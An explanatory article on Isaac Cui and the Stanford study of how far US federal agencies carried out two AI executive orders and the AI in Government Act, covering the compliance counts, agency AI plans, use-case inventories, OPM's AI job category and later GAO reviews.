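# Isaac Cui on the bureaucratic challenge of implementing US federal AI governance

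## Who is Isaac Cui, and which laws did his study examine?

Isaac Cui is a legal researcher and a member of Stanford Law School's class of 2025. With Christie Lawrence and Daniel Ho, he studied whether the US federal government had followed its own laws on artificial intelligence (AI). They split two executive orders and one statute into 45 requirements and, in late 2022, searched the public record for evidence that the responsible officials had acted. They could confirm action on fewer than 40 percent. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) describe their study, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, as the first systematic empirical assessment of how far the government had carried out the three laws.

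The study's subject is narrower than "AI regulation" usually suggests, because most of the duties fell on the government itself. These duties included publishing a plan, listing the AI systems an agency uses, writing guidance for other agencies, and estimating how many AI specialists to hire. They still matter for regulating others, because an agency that cannot list its own AI systems is poorly placed to supervise anyone else's.

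### Cui and his co-authors

Cui studied physics and politics at Pomona College in California, in the class of 2020. He spent a semester in Washington as an intern in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, and in Pomona College's *Isaac Cui '20 Heading to Stanford Law as a Knight-Hennessy Scholar* he said he found voting rights work the most compelling. A Marshall Scholarship, which pays for American graduates to study in Britain, funded his master's degrees in regulation and in applied social data science at the London School of Economics. He entered Stanford Law School in 2022. His student profile, Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Isaac Cui*, lists the law of democracy as his main interest and public interest law as his intended career. Neither profile mentions AI. He worked on AI as a graduate student fellow at Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which helps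 government agencies use data science and machine learning.

Lawrence was in Stanford's class of 2024, studying for a law degree there and a master's degree in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. Ho is a Stanford law professor who directs RegLab. When the conference paper came out, he sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president.

Cui's later publications also concern whether governments have the people they need. In September 2023, he, Ho and the Stanford law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell published a policy brief, *Talent exchanges for state governments*, through the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. They urged states to copy a federal scheme for borrowing experts from universities and nonprofits.

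A much longer article, *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), examines that federal scheme, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, under which someone from a university or nonprofit can work temporarily inside a federal agency while still employed by the home institution. In 2022 people on such assignments filled nearly one in eight full-time-equivalent positions at the National Science Foundation. The White House's National AI Director also served on such an assignment. The article attributes the practice to agencies' difficulty hiring technical specialists by ordinary routes. Cui and his colleagues defend it, with more safeguards, against critics who worry about conflicts of interest when outside organisations pay for government staff. They concede that temporary assignments cannot fundamentally change the federal workforce.

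The article looks at one way agencies find people to do the tasks that the earlier compliance study counted as unfinished. Cui and colleagues cite White House officials who called workforce problems one of the biggest barriers to carrying out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Others at Stanford kept tracking AI orders, apparently without Cui. Ho's publication list, *Other Writing*, credits Lawrence but not Cui on two 2023 pieces that followed the Biden order. Stanford Law School's *SLS Students and Faculty Honored with Awards, Fellowships* (2025) lists Cui for a community leadership award and a place on a national honour roll for pro bono work.

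### From white paper to conference paper

The authors did most of their searching between late October and mid-November 2022. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and RegLab first published the results on 20 December 2022 in a white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy*.

In August 2023 the authors presented a scholarly version in Montreal at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society that two computing associations, AAAI and ACM, run jointly. The paper won a best paper award. Its headline results are the same as the white paper's, and its counts still describe November 2022, but the authors related the results to earlier research on bureaucracies and on public registers of AI systems, and updated some of the legal background to the spring of 2023. The white paper calls the 2020 executive order the "AI in Government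 Order", which is easy to confuse with the AI in Government Act, a different law that the authors also examined. The conference paper calls it the Trustworthy AI Order.

### A question about capacity

Lawrence and colleagues study whether the federal bureaucracy can do what the law already requires of it, an ability political scientists call state capacity. Most arguments about government and AI concern what the rules should be. Lawrence and colleagues divide that debate into disagreements about how large a role the state should have next to industry and civil society, and disagreements about instruments, such as whether precise rules work better than broad standards. They set both aside to focus on how a government carries out those choices once it has made them.

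Because of this separation, readers can accept the count of completed tasks whether they think the two orders were too friendly to industry or asked too much of busy agencies. The count doesn't measure whether the tasks were wise, but it is relevant to proposals for new rules, because even a good law will change little if agencies cannot carry it out.

The study cites earlier research that gave reason to expect problems with implementation. Bolton, Potter and Thrower analysed 22,000 regulations that had passed through the White House's regulatory review office. They found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads in that office had hindered presidents in advancing even their priority rules.

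In Stanford Law School's *RegLab Students Make an Impact with Award-Winning Scholarship on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cui explained why the exercise mattered. He said that if agencies were systematically unable to meet the requirements "when no one was watching", that might reflect constraints on them, namely a failure to make AI a strategic priority and a lack of resources.

The reasoning is sensible up to a point. An agency that expects a congressional hearing next week can pull staff off other work to meet a deadline, so compliance without scrutiny is a better gauge of routine capacity. But a well-staffed agency may also neglect a duty that nobody enforces. From outside, this looks the same as a lack of capacity, because in both cases the document is missing from the website. Cui's wording allows for this, since he said "might" and referred to a failure to prioritise, which is closer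 to unwillingness than to inability. The article's summary of the authors' joint view is firmer. It says that the results "strongly show" a lack of senior leadership and capacity, and that this bodes ill for more ambitious AI policies.

Only the explanation above and a one-sentence description of the agencies' duties, both in the article, come from Cui alone. Lawrence makes the article's call for more resources and for senior AI officials in agencies, and Ho credited the two students with leading a "Herculean effort" to track what agencies had done. Cui, Lawrence and Ho together produced the findings, diagnosis and recommendations in the white paper and the conference paper.

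### The bodies that had to act

The authors chose to study binding laws, whereas much federal AI policy is voluntary. For example, agencies and companies can choose whether to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It has the force of law within the government, but a later president can revoke it without Congress, while a statute lasts until Congress changes it.

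The authors left out two other candidate statutes. An advisory committee was already responsible for tracking the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and a law on AI training for federal purchasing staff had passed only in October 2022, too recently for a fair test.

Much of the work under the three chosen laws fell to four central bodies:

- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that oversees agency spending and issues instructions that agencies must follow. It had to write most of the guidance.
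- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets hiring and job-classification policy for the civil service. Its tasks concerned the AI workforce.
- The General Services Administration (GSA) handles purchasing, property and shared technology services for other agencies. It had to set up a support centre for AI.
- The Chief Information Officers Council (CIO Council) brings together the senior technology officials of the agencies. It had to tell agencies how to list their uses of AI.

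### The AI Leadership Order

President Trump signed the first of the three laws, *Executive Order 13859*, on 11 February 2019. It opens by claiming that the United States leads the world in AI research and deployment, and presents continued leadership as vital to economic and national security. The order was meant to promote AI at least as much as to control it. It set six objectives: invest in AI research; open up government data, models and computing power; reduce barriers to the use of AI; shape technical standards; train a workforce; and protect the American advantage in technologies that matter to national security.

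Each objective came with tasks for particular officials. Heads of research agencies had to prioritize AI in their budgets. Several departments, along with NASA and the National Science Foundation, had to give AI projects priority on their high-performance computers. NIST had to produce a plan for federal involvement in technical standards. OMB had to ask the public how the government could improve access to its data.

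The duty that matters most for the study concerned regulation, and it had two stages. OMB first had to issue a memorandum on how agencies should approach the regulation of AI in the private sector. Agencies with regulatory powers then had to publish what the authors call Agency AI Plans, showing how they would act consistently with it. OMB's memorandum, dated November 2020, supplied a template. An agency had to set out:

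- the statutes that gave it power to regulate AI;
- the AI-related information it was collecting from the organisations it regulated;
- any legal limits on collecting or sharing that information;
- the regulatory barriers to AI that outside parties had reported;
- the regulatory actions it was considering.

The order applied to "implementing agencies". Whether an agency counted as one depended on its AI activities and on a decision by the co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI, a White House committee. Only implementing agencies with regulatory authority had to produce a plan. Neither the order nor OMB's memorandum named the agencies. The authors asked a member of the committee but received no answer, so they drew up their own approximate list.

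### The Trustworthy AI Order

The Trump administration also issued the second order, on 3 December 2020, near the end of its term. *Executive Order 13960* (2020) dealt with the government's own use of AI, whereas the AI Leadership Order dealt mostly with research and industry. The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* summarised the order's aims as more effective services and greater public trust in the technology.

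The order laid down nine principles for any AI that a covered agency designs, buys or uses. Some concern performance, such as accuracy, reliability and security. Others require that people be able to understand a system, trace responsibility for it and monitor it regularly. These principles are too general for an engineer or a purchasing officer to apply directly. The order gave OMB the job of making them specific and required it to publish a roadmap of the guidance it intended to write or revise. OPM had to examine how federal staff-rotation programmes could bring more AI expertise into agencies.

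The most concrete duty was the AI use-case inventory. Every year, each covered agency had to list the ways it used AI, identify any that conflicted with the order and draw up plans to fix them. It had to share the list with the CIO Council and other agencies, and then make it public. The order covered nearly the whole executive branch but exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and independent regulatory agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress later wrote the inventory duty into statute in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023.

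### The AI in Government Act

Congress passed the third law in 2020 as part of a much larger package, Public Law 116-260. It was meant to give agencies the resources and guidance to use AI effectively and ethically, and its main duties fell on the central bodies. GSA had to create an AI Center of Excellence to help other agencies adopt the technology. OMB had to issue a memorandum on buying and using AI and on ways to reduce discrimination and bias, and each agency then had to post a plan for following it. OPM had to create an "occupational series" for AI, an official job category under which agencies can recruit and classify staff, and estimate how many AI workers each agency needed.

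The statute and the Trustworthy AI Order both called for OMB guidance on the government's own AI. Congress later required OMB's director to consider the order's principles when writing the guidance due under the statute, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code notes.

By the time the authors began searching, the due dates for these duties had all passed. Lawrence and colleagues give them as follows.

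| Due | Responsible body | Duty | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | OMB | Ask the public how to improve access to federal data for AI | AI Leadership Order |
| May 2021 | Agencies with regulatory powers | Publish Agency AI Plans | AI Leadership Order |
| May 2021 | OPM | Send Congress a plan for an AI job category | AI in Government Act |
| October 2021 | OMB | Issue a memorandum on buying and using AI | AI in Government Act |
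| March 2022 | Nearly all agencies | Publish AI use-case inventories | Trustworthy AI Order |
| April 2022 | Agencies | Post plans for following OMB's memorandum | AI in Government Act |
| July 2022 | OPM | Create the job category and estimate each agency's AI workforce needs | AI in Government Act |

Several of these duties depended on others being done first. An agency could not write a plan for following an OMB memorandum until OMB issued it, and it could not be sure what belonged in an inventory until the CIO Council explained the format. A delay at OMB or the CIO Council could therefore hold up dozens of agencies.

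## How many of the 45 legal requirements had been carried out?

Lawrence and colleagues could confirm that officials had carried out 12 of the 45 requirements, or 27 percent. They concluded that officials had failed to carry out seven. For the other 26, more than half, they could not tell from public evidence. The headline figure of "fewer than 40 percent" is true but imprecise, and it doesn't show how many requirements could not be verified either way.

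### From legal text to a count

The authors read each law line by line, looking for instructions such as "shall publish", "shall review" or "shall consider". Each instruction became a row in a tracker, alongside the body responsible, the expected result and any due date. They left out one duty under the Trustworthy AI Order because its deadline had not yet passed. They sorted the remaining 45 into three types:

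- Duties with a deadline (26) called for a document or result by a set date, such as NIST's plan for technical standards.
- Open-ended duties (4) called for a particular result but set no date. GSA's AI Center of Excellence is an example.
- Ongoing duties (15) had no deadline and often no defined product. Research agencies, for instance, had to treat AI as a priority when they drew up budgets.

The researchers then searched public sources and recorded the status of each duty as of 23 November 2022. They counted a duty with a deadline as implemented if the responsible body had produced the required result, even if it was late. If a duty had no deadline, they counted it as implemented when public information strongly suggested that agencies were doing the work.

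The 12 successes include at least three requirements that were carried out late, so there would have been at most nine if late work had not counted. OMB issued its memorandum on regulating private-sector AI about 16 months after the due date. A White House committee's report on cloud computing for AI research was about as late, and OMB's request for public comment on federal data came two months late.

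The line between "not implemented" and "unknown" is harder to follow. Under the authors' rules, a duty with a deadline counted as not implemented if they found no public confirmation that anyone had done it, while a duty counted as unknown if nobody had reported on it publicly, often because the law required no report. A duty with a deadline and no public record could fit either rule. In most cases, the authors seem to have decided based on whether the law called for something the public should have been able to see. An inventory missing from an agency's website is good evidence of failure. The authors also coded the plan that OPM had to send Congress as not implemented, but the evidence for that is weaker because OPM could have sent the plan without publishing it.

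Cui and his co-authors say they resolved ambiguity in the agencies' favour, assuming that officials were at least making good-faith efforts. This kept doubtful cases out of the "not implemented" column but did not raise the headline figure, which includes only confirmed successes.

### The results

| Law | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented | Total | Share implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
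| AI Leadership Order | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 | 39% |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 | 13% |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 17% |
| All three | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 | 27% |

These counts come from the detailed tables in the conference paper's appendix, which list every duty by section number. The main text is less reliable. It gives the number of requirements implemented as 11 of 45, "or roughly 27 percent", but 11 would be 24 percent, and the appendix tables add up to 12. The summary table also swaps the headings "implemented" and "not implemented". As a result, the AI in Government Act appears to have gone best, with 67 percent of its duties done, when 67 percent is the share that officials had failed to do.

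The paper also has two smaller inconsistencies. One passage says the status of 54 percent of the Trustworthy AI Order's requirements was unknown, but 12 of 16 is 75 percent. The paper also cites a national security memorandum as a requirement coded as not implemented, but the appendix tables do not list it among the seven in that category. None of these errors would change the finding that officials had visibly completed only a minority of the requirements.

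The evidence for some of the successes is also weak. For the duty to give AI projects priority on high-performance computers, the evidence was a government web page listing six computing resources useful to AI researchers. The page shows that the computers were available, but not that AI projects got priority.

All seven confirmed failures involved duties with deadlines. Officials had carried out seven of the 26 duties with deadlines and missed seven, and the status of the other 12 was unknown. They had carried out five of the 19 duties without deadlines, and the status of the other 14 was unknown. The success rates are almost identical, at 27 and 26 percent. Lawrence and colleagues correctly report that, within the two executive orders, officials carried out a larger share of the duties with deadlines. The difference disappears when the AI in Government Act is included, because officials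 missed all four of its deadlines.

Failure to carry out a requirement is much easier to detect when the requirement has a deadline. The Trustworthy AI Order, for example, expects agencies to take part in interagency bodies that promote its principles, but there is no date after which an agency is in breach and no document whose absence would reveal the breach. Minutes might show that an agency attended, but a failure to find any would not prove that it stayed away. Seven is therefore better read as the minimum number of duties officials had neglected than as an estimate of the total.

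### The four missed duties of the AI in Government Act

Two of the seven failures came under the Trustworthy AI Order: OMB had not published its roadmap of planned guidance, and many agencies had not published inventories. A third was the Agency AI Plans required by the AI Leadership Order. The other four came from the AI in Government Act:

- OPM had not sent Congress a plan for an AI job category.
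- OMB had not issued its memorandum on buying and using AI, which eventually appeared in 2024.
- Agencies had not posted plans for following that memorandum.
- OPM had neither created the job category nor estimated how many AI workers each agency needed.

The job category matters because federal AI work spans several existing occupational series, including data science, mathematics and information technology, which makes it hard to count the AI specialists the government employs.

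In July 2023, a year after the deadline, OPM published a list of 57 competencies for AI work, 14 of them technical. In early 2024 it began surveying federal employees who worked with AI. Government Executive's *OPM announces survey to analyze AI in government jobs* (2024) described the survey as the second step in a years-long process. Around that time Ho complained of "puzzling delays and lack of transparency". In comments to the news site Nextgov/FCW, which Stanford Law School reposted, he warned that without a forecast and a job category the White House's AI "talent surge" could become a "talent blip".

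In April 2024, OPM decided not to create the new AI job series that many had expected. Hinton (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, explained on OPM's behalf that AI work draws on many disciplines and may belong in more than one series. Agencies could instead add "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in parentheses to the existing job titles of people who spend most of their time on such work. OPM set a lower threshold for whether a position involved AI work at all, requiring a quarter of the employee's time along with other criteria, so someone who spends a third of the week on AI could meet the definition without qualifying for the title.

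Congress had required OPM to create a new series or update an existing one, and OPM maintained that its guidance met this requirement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, disagreed. In a status note added to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO recorded that as of May 2024 OPM had done neither. GAO has the stronger argument, because adding a label in parentheses does not change the series itself. OPM did also give agencies useful advice on grading and assessing AI staff.

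OPM's later work has not produced a separate occupational series for AI. In November 2024, OPM announced AI competencies for civil engineers, citing the same Act (OPM, 2024). By 2026 it was rewriting the standards for all 604 occupational series and hoping to reduce their number, according to a Nextgov/FCW report reposted by beSpacific. That makes a new AI series unlikely, but the rewrite could still satisfy the Act if OPM adds AI skills to existing series.

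OPM made more progress on the workforce estimate. Hinton reported that OPM had finished estimating each agency's AI staff and had prepared the two-year and five-year forecasts that the Act also required. GAO accepted this, though OPM handled the figures separately from its public guidance. Government Executive's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent* (2025) reported that hundreds of thousands of employees, including AI and technology staff, had left the government under the Trump administration's workforce cuts. The forecasts were completed by the spring of 2024 and are very unlikely to have accounted for those departures.

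Congress also has not obtained the information it wanted. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on improving the civil service, argued in *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (January 2026) that agencies still tell lawmakers too little about occupations, hiring problems and talent gaps. In August 2026, OPM told agencies to include strategies for hiring AI specialists in staffing plans due by 30 September, according to *OPM Directs Agencies to Prioritize AI and Tech Hiring* (Bordoloi, 2026). The instruction revives part of the Act's purpose four years after the original deadline.

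### Agency AI Plans

The tracker has a single row for the Agency AI Plans, in which regulators had to set out their powers over private-sector AI, but Cui and his co-authors also checked the plans agency by agency. There was no official list of who owed a plan, so they checked 41 agencies: the 15 cabinet departments, six other cabinet-level bodies with regulatory or rule-making authority, the 19 agencies that federal law defines as independent regulators, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which they included because it had a seat at the National Security Council.

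They looked for each agency's plan in four ways that a member of the public might try: the web address where OMB had told agencies to post the plans, a Google search, the agency's own search box, and the library on AI.gov, the government's AI website. They found five plans, from the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS) and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and USAID. Eighteen months after the deadline, the other 36 agencies, or 88 percent, had published nothing that qualified. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, had an AI strategy, but it lacked the detail OMB had asked for.

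The authors acknowledge that their list may include agencies that owed no plan. It contains the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which mainly decides disputes over workplace safety citations, and OMB itself, which wrote the instructions. But few agencies had published a plan even on a narrower list. Only three of the 15 cabinet departments had, and none of the 19 independent regulators had. The cabinet departments without a published plan included the Department of Transportation, whose sub-agencies oversee civil aviation and set safety standards for cars.

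GAO later confirmed that the list was missing because the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had never told agencies which of them had to comply. The office rejected GAO's recommendation that it do so. In 2024, the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior still had not submitted their plans and were promising to do so by that December, more than three years late.

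The count of published plans also treats a plan with no content the same as a detailed one. The Department of Energy posted a template with "None" in every section. HHS identified 11 statutes that gave it direct or indirect power to regulate AI, along with 32 collections of AI-related information, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned regulatory actions. The barriers included data isolated in separate systems and worries about sharing health records. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the detail in HHS's plan to earlier work, including a department-wide AI strategy and the Food and Drug Administration's action plan for AI-based medical devices.

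Neglect may not be the only reason Energy left its form blank. OMB asked agencies to identify statutes "specifically governing" their regulation of AI. Few laws mention AI by name, so an official who read the question literally could truthfully answer "none". HHS read the question more broadly and included two statutes that do not mention AI but might apply to it. HHS was the only one of the 41 agencies to publish a plan naming any law under which it could regulate AI, or any regulatory action it was planning, so the public could learn very little from these documents about how the government meant to regulate AI outside health care.

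### Objections to the count

The authors relied on public sources, so they may have missed work that agencies did in private. They concede this, but answer that missed deadlines are significant in such a fast-moving field, as is the difficulty of finding out what agencies had done. This answer is persuasive where the law required publication, since an unpublished inventory fails the requirement. It is much weaker for the 26 requirements whose status they could not determine. If agencies had carried out all of them privately, the true completion rate would have been 84 percent.

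Later evidence makes such a good outcome unlikely. The Trustworthy AI Order required OPM to list the government's staff-rotation programmes and to report on how agencies could use them to gain AI expertise. Cui and his coauthors coded both requirements as unknown. OPM later told GAO that it had created the list after requesting data from agencies in June 2023, and it published its recommendations in February 2024. Neither document existed at the time of the coauthors' search, so neither requirement had been carried out by then. Two cases are little evidence about the other 24 unknowns, but they lower the highest possible completion rate to 80 percent.

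Another objection is that the count treats every duty as equally important. Lawrence and colleagues agree that the duties are not equal, and they published the full tracker so that readers could judge individual items. They thought several of the most important tasks had been left undone. The totals also depend on how they divided the laws into rows. OMB's missing memorandum counts as two failures, one for OMB and one for the agencies, which had no memorandum to base their plans on. OPM's job category and workforce estimate, however, share one row, although OPM later finished the estimate but, in GAO's view, not the category. With only 45 rows, a few such choices can change the overall rate by several percentage points.

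The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI is any different from other policy fields. Agencies miss legal deadlines of all kinds. Cui and his co-authors write "Perhaps that is so" of the suggestion that AI is typical, and add that few comparable studies exist. Stanford HAI's later tracker, *By the Numbers*, doesn't provide a comparison either, because it covers the 150 requirements of President Biden's 2023 order, which was also about AI. Stanford HAI stopped updating the tracker after President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The finding that officials left AI duties undone holds without a benchmark, but it shows less about the cause. If agencies are just as late with duties on procurement or cybersecurity, hiring more AI specialists would fix only part of the problem.

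## How complete were agencies' public lists of their AI uses?

In November 2022, nearly half of the federal agencies with known uses of AI had not published the AI use-case inventory that the Trustworthy AI Order required. The published inventories left out some of the government's best-documented AI systems. Agencies have since listed thousands more uses, but for most of the riskiest systems they still haven't reported all the safeguards the rules require.

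### What belonged in an inventory

The CIO Council issued instructions and a spreadsheet template in October 2021. The required fields included each project's stage and whether the agency could release the entry. The duty to list AI uses covered AI that agencies bought or built, and AI embedded in larger systems. It did not cover classified or sensitive uses, national security systems, research and development, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

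Agencies had to submit their spreadsheets within the government by 22 March 2022. Lawrence and colleagues treat March as the publication deadline too, but the order gave agencies 120 days after finishing an inventory to publish it. An agency that finished on the last day therefore had until July, which was still months before Lawrence and colleagues did their search.

To work out which agencies had to produce an inventory, the authors started from a directory of 278 executive bodies published by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. They removed defunct bodies and the defence, intelligence and independent regulatory agencies that the order exempted. After a few other adjustments, they had 220. They searched for each inventory in the same four ways they had searched for the Agency AI Plans. They argue that a list does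 not serve its purpose if the public cannot easily find it.

### How the failure rate depends on the agencies counted

| Agencies counted | Without an inventory | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies and sub-agencies | 168 | 220 | 76% |
| All, grouped by parent agency | 61 | 78 | 78% |
| Large agencies and sub-agencies (over 400 employees) | 78 | 125 | 62% |
| Large, grouped by parent agency | 21 | 37 | 57% |
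| Agencies and sub-agencies with known AI uses | 23 | 49 | 47% |
| Large parent agencies with known AI uses | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| CFO Act agencies covered by the order | 5 | 22 | 23% |

When the authors counted sub-agencies separately, they credited one with an inventory if its parent's list included at least one of its uses. The Justice Department, for example, published an inventory with entries from the Drug Enforcement Administration and the FBI, but the authors' list had 14 Justice sub-agencies. The department and those two bureaus passed and the other 12 failed, a failure rate of 80 percent. When sub-agencies are grouped with their parent, the same inventory makes Justice fully compliant. Both results are somewhat inaccurate, because some of the 12 may have had no AI to report, and grouping lets a single entry from one bureau clear a whole department.

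The 76 percent figure has the same weakness on a larger scale, since it includes many small bodies that may not have used AI at all. The rows for agencies with known uses are the fairest test because they largely exclude such bodies. Those uses were identified in *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report to ACUS that Ho wrote with David Freeman Engstrom, Catherine Sharkey and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Between January and August 2019, their team searched the web for machine learning projects at 142 large agencies and found 157 projects at 64 of them. They counted a project if the agency had used or considered using the technology for a core function, and left out pure research. Cui and his co-authors then removed bodies not subject to the inventory requirement, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which left 49 agencies.

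This test also has problems. Some of the projects were only under consideration in 2019, and agencies could have dropped others by 2022. The authors rechecked the 23 parent agencies and found the evidence less clear for two, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission. Neither had an inventory, so leaving them out would lower the failure rate from 48 to 43 percent. On the other hand, the list of known users was probably too short, because the 2020 report used a narrower definition of AI than the order did and agencies had had three more years to adopt the technology.

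The conference paper also gives inconsistent counts. According to its text, 11 of these 23 agencies had published, but its appendix lists 12 that had and 11 that had not. The 48 percent figure matches the appendix.

The CFO Act agencies did best: 17 of the 22 covered by the order had published an inventory or a statement that they had no relevant uses. This test is more lenient because it counts the Department of Housing and Urban Development's statement, which the authors had good reason to doubt. Still, the gap between failure rates of 23 and 76 percent means that the failures were concentrated among sub-agencies and smaller independent bodies.

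### Well-known systems that were missing

A published inventory could still leave out important systems. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed other AI uses by Customs and Border Protection but omitted the Traveler Verification Service, which matches travellers' faces as they enter and leave the country. The agency had built a public website about the technology and published six privacy assessments of its border biometrics, so secrecy is an unconvincing explanation for the omission.

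The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses machine learning in its Return Review Program to detect tax refund fraud. The IRS had published a privacy assessment of the program, and government watchdogs had criticised it in public reports. The program did not appear in any public AI inventory because neither the IRS nor its parent department, the Treasury, had published one.

The Social Security Administration published an inventory of five uses but left out a system that flags high-risk transactions for fraud investigators. This is a weaker example of an omission because the agency did not seem to have fully introduced the system. One section of the order called for "current and planned uses", while another limited its scope to existing and new ones, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether an unfinished system belonged on the list.

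The entries also varied in detail. The immigration service estimated that a fingerprint model could catch 98 percent of rejected submissions, though prints would have to be retaken in 11 percent of encounters. The Labor Department described how it had gradually extended software that classifies reports of workplace injuries, until the software was assigning 85 percent of the codes. The FBI's entry for a system that ranks tips from the public gave no performance figures. The order did not appear to require such detail.

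### What the instructions left unclear

Lawrence and colleagues trace much of the inconsistency to gaps in the instructions. Neither the order nor the CIO Council's guidance made clear whether an agency with no AI uses had to post a notice saying so. HUD, the National Science Foundation and NIST posted one, but most agencies without an inventory posted nothing, so outsiders could not tell whether they had no AI or had ignored the order. Even the notices were unreliable, since HUD had announced an AI platform for detecting fraud in grant spending the year before it reported having no AI uses.

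The instructions were also unclear about who should report for a sub-agency. Every inventory except NIST's came from a parent agency, and some parent agencies had apparently heard from only a few of their offices. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses, all from three offices. Its fossil energy office listed none, although it had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Each of the three reporting offices named a single contact person for all its entries, from which the authors infer that other offices may have had nobody assigned to the task.

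The hardest problem was deciding what counted as AI. The order borrowed a definition from a 2018 defence law that includes any techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could describe a lot of ordinary software. The exemption for research was just as hard to apply. Of the Commerce Department's 49 entries, 36 were scientific research uses from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the government's weather and ocean agency. An agency that read the exemption more strictly might have listed far fewer. The weather agency therefore looked like a much heavier user of AI than the border agency, which had left out a facial recognition system it used daily.

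### Which agencies published after the white paper?

The conference paper names eight agencies that posted an inventory or an explanation after the white paper came out in December 2022. At most six of these postings were new, because the white paper's appendix had already credited the Departments of the Interior and Transportation with inventories in November. The other six agencies were the Departments of Education, the Treasury, and Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, and the Small Business Administration. HUD's may not have been new either, since the authors had already found its statement that it had no AI uses.

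The SBA cannot have posted a real inventory at that point, because it published its first one, with seven uses, in March 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. Between 2021 and 2023, its officials believed they had nothing to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). Yet Cui and his co-authors cite a 2020 press report about AI helping the SBA process pandemic payroll loans. In 2026 GAO warned that the SBA still lacked procedures for publishing its inventory and risked breaking the Advancing American AI Act, the part of the 2022 defence law that made inventories a legal requirement.

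The authors do not claim credit for the new publications. Congress passed that law in the same month the white paper appeared, which gave agencies another reason to act.

### GAO checks the contents

Cui and his coauthors had mainly checked whether agencies had an inventory. In December 2023, GAO published a review of what the inventories contained. It covered 23 CFO Act agencies, all but the Defense Department, and used both the public lists and those agencies had sent to OMB. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which about 200 were in operation. The other three reported none.

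Only five of the 20 agencies had supplied all the required information for every use. The other 15 had left fields blank or made errors, and two had included systems that they later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and 15 of these called for an agency to correct its inventory.

Progress was slow. The Department of Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO found that gaps remained. The departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy and the Interior promised corrections by various dates in late 2024.

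### From 710 entries to 3,611

Published totals for later years conflict, mainly because OMB kept adding late submissions. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, announced more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies for 2024. Eight days later the total had reached 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*.

The growth rate for 2025 depends on which of these totals is the starting point. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses, up 105 percent from the early 2024 count of 1,757. The rise from OMB's later figure was 69 percent, which Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also reports. Government Executive reports 56 submitting agencies, while Brookings and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*,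 a tally built from OMB's data file, both count 41.

| Inventory | Agencies listing uses | Uses | Marked as higher-risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | about 1,200 | not recorded | GAO |
| 2023 | 21 | 710 | not recorded | Brookings |
| 2024 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 | OMB |
| 2025 | 41 | 3,611 | 445 | AI Analytics |

The apparent fall between 2022 and 2023 is not good evidence that agencies used less AI, because GAO had access to unpublished lists.

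Some of the later growth also comes from changes in reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, attributed the jump to the inclusion of research projects and said actual use had not changed in a major way, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA had been one of the two agencies with the most uses in GAO's 2022 figures, before its total fell to 18. Without NASA, the government-wide total still rose by about half between 2024 and 2025.

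The number of systems in operation is better evidence of real growth. GAO found about 200 in the 2022 inventories, and AI Analytics counts 1,040 in those for 2025. The later figure covers more agencies, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Agencies marked fewer than a third of the 3,611 entries for 2025 as deployed. The rest are mostly plans, pilots and retired systems.

The entries also differ in scale. Federal employees told Brookings that some agencies listed statistical programming languages as separate AI uses, sometimes more than once. An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of CFO Act agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, yet a chatbot provided that widely might add only one entry to the total. Some agencies now publish a separate list of commercial AI products, which partly fills the gap left by the 2020 exemption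 for common software.

Coverage has clearly improved in one respect. Independent regulators, which the 2020 order exempted, now publish inventories under later rules. OMB's 2024 list has 50 uses from the Federal Reserve Board and 28 from the Securities and Exchange Commission. HUD listed six uses and the National Science Foundation listed 16, after both reported none in 2022.

### Missing safeguards for high-impact systems

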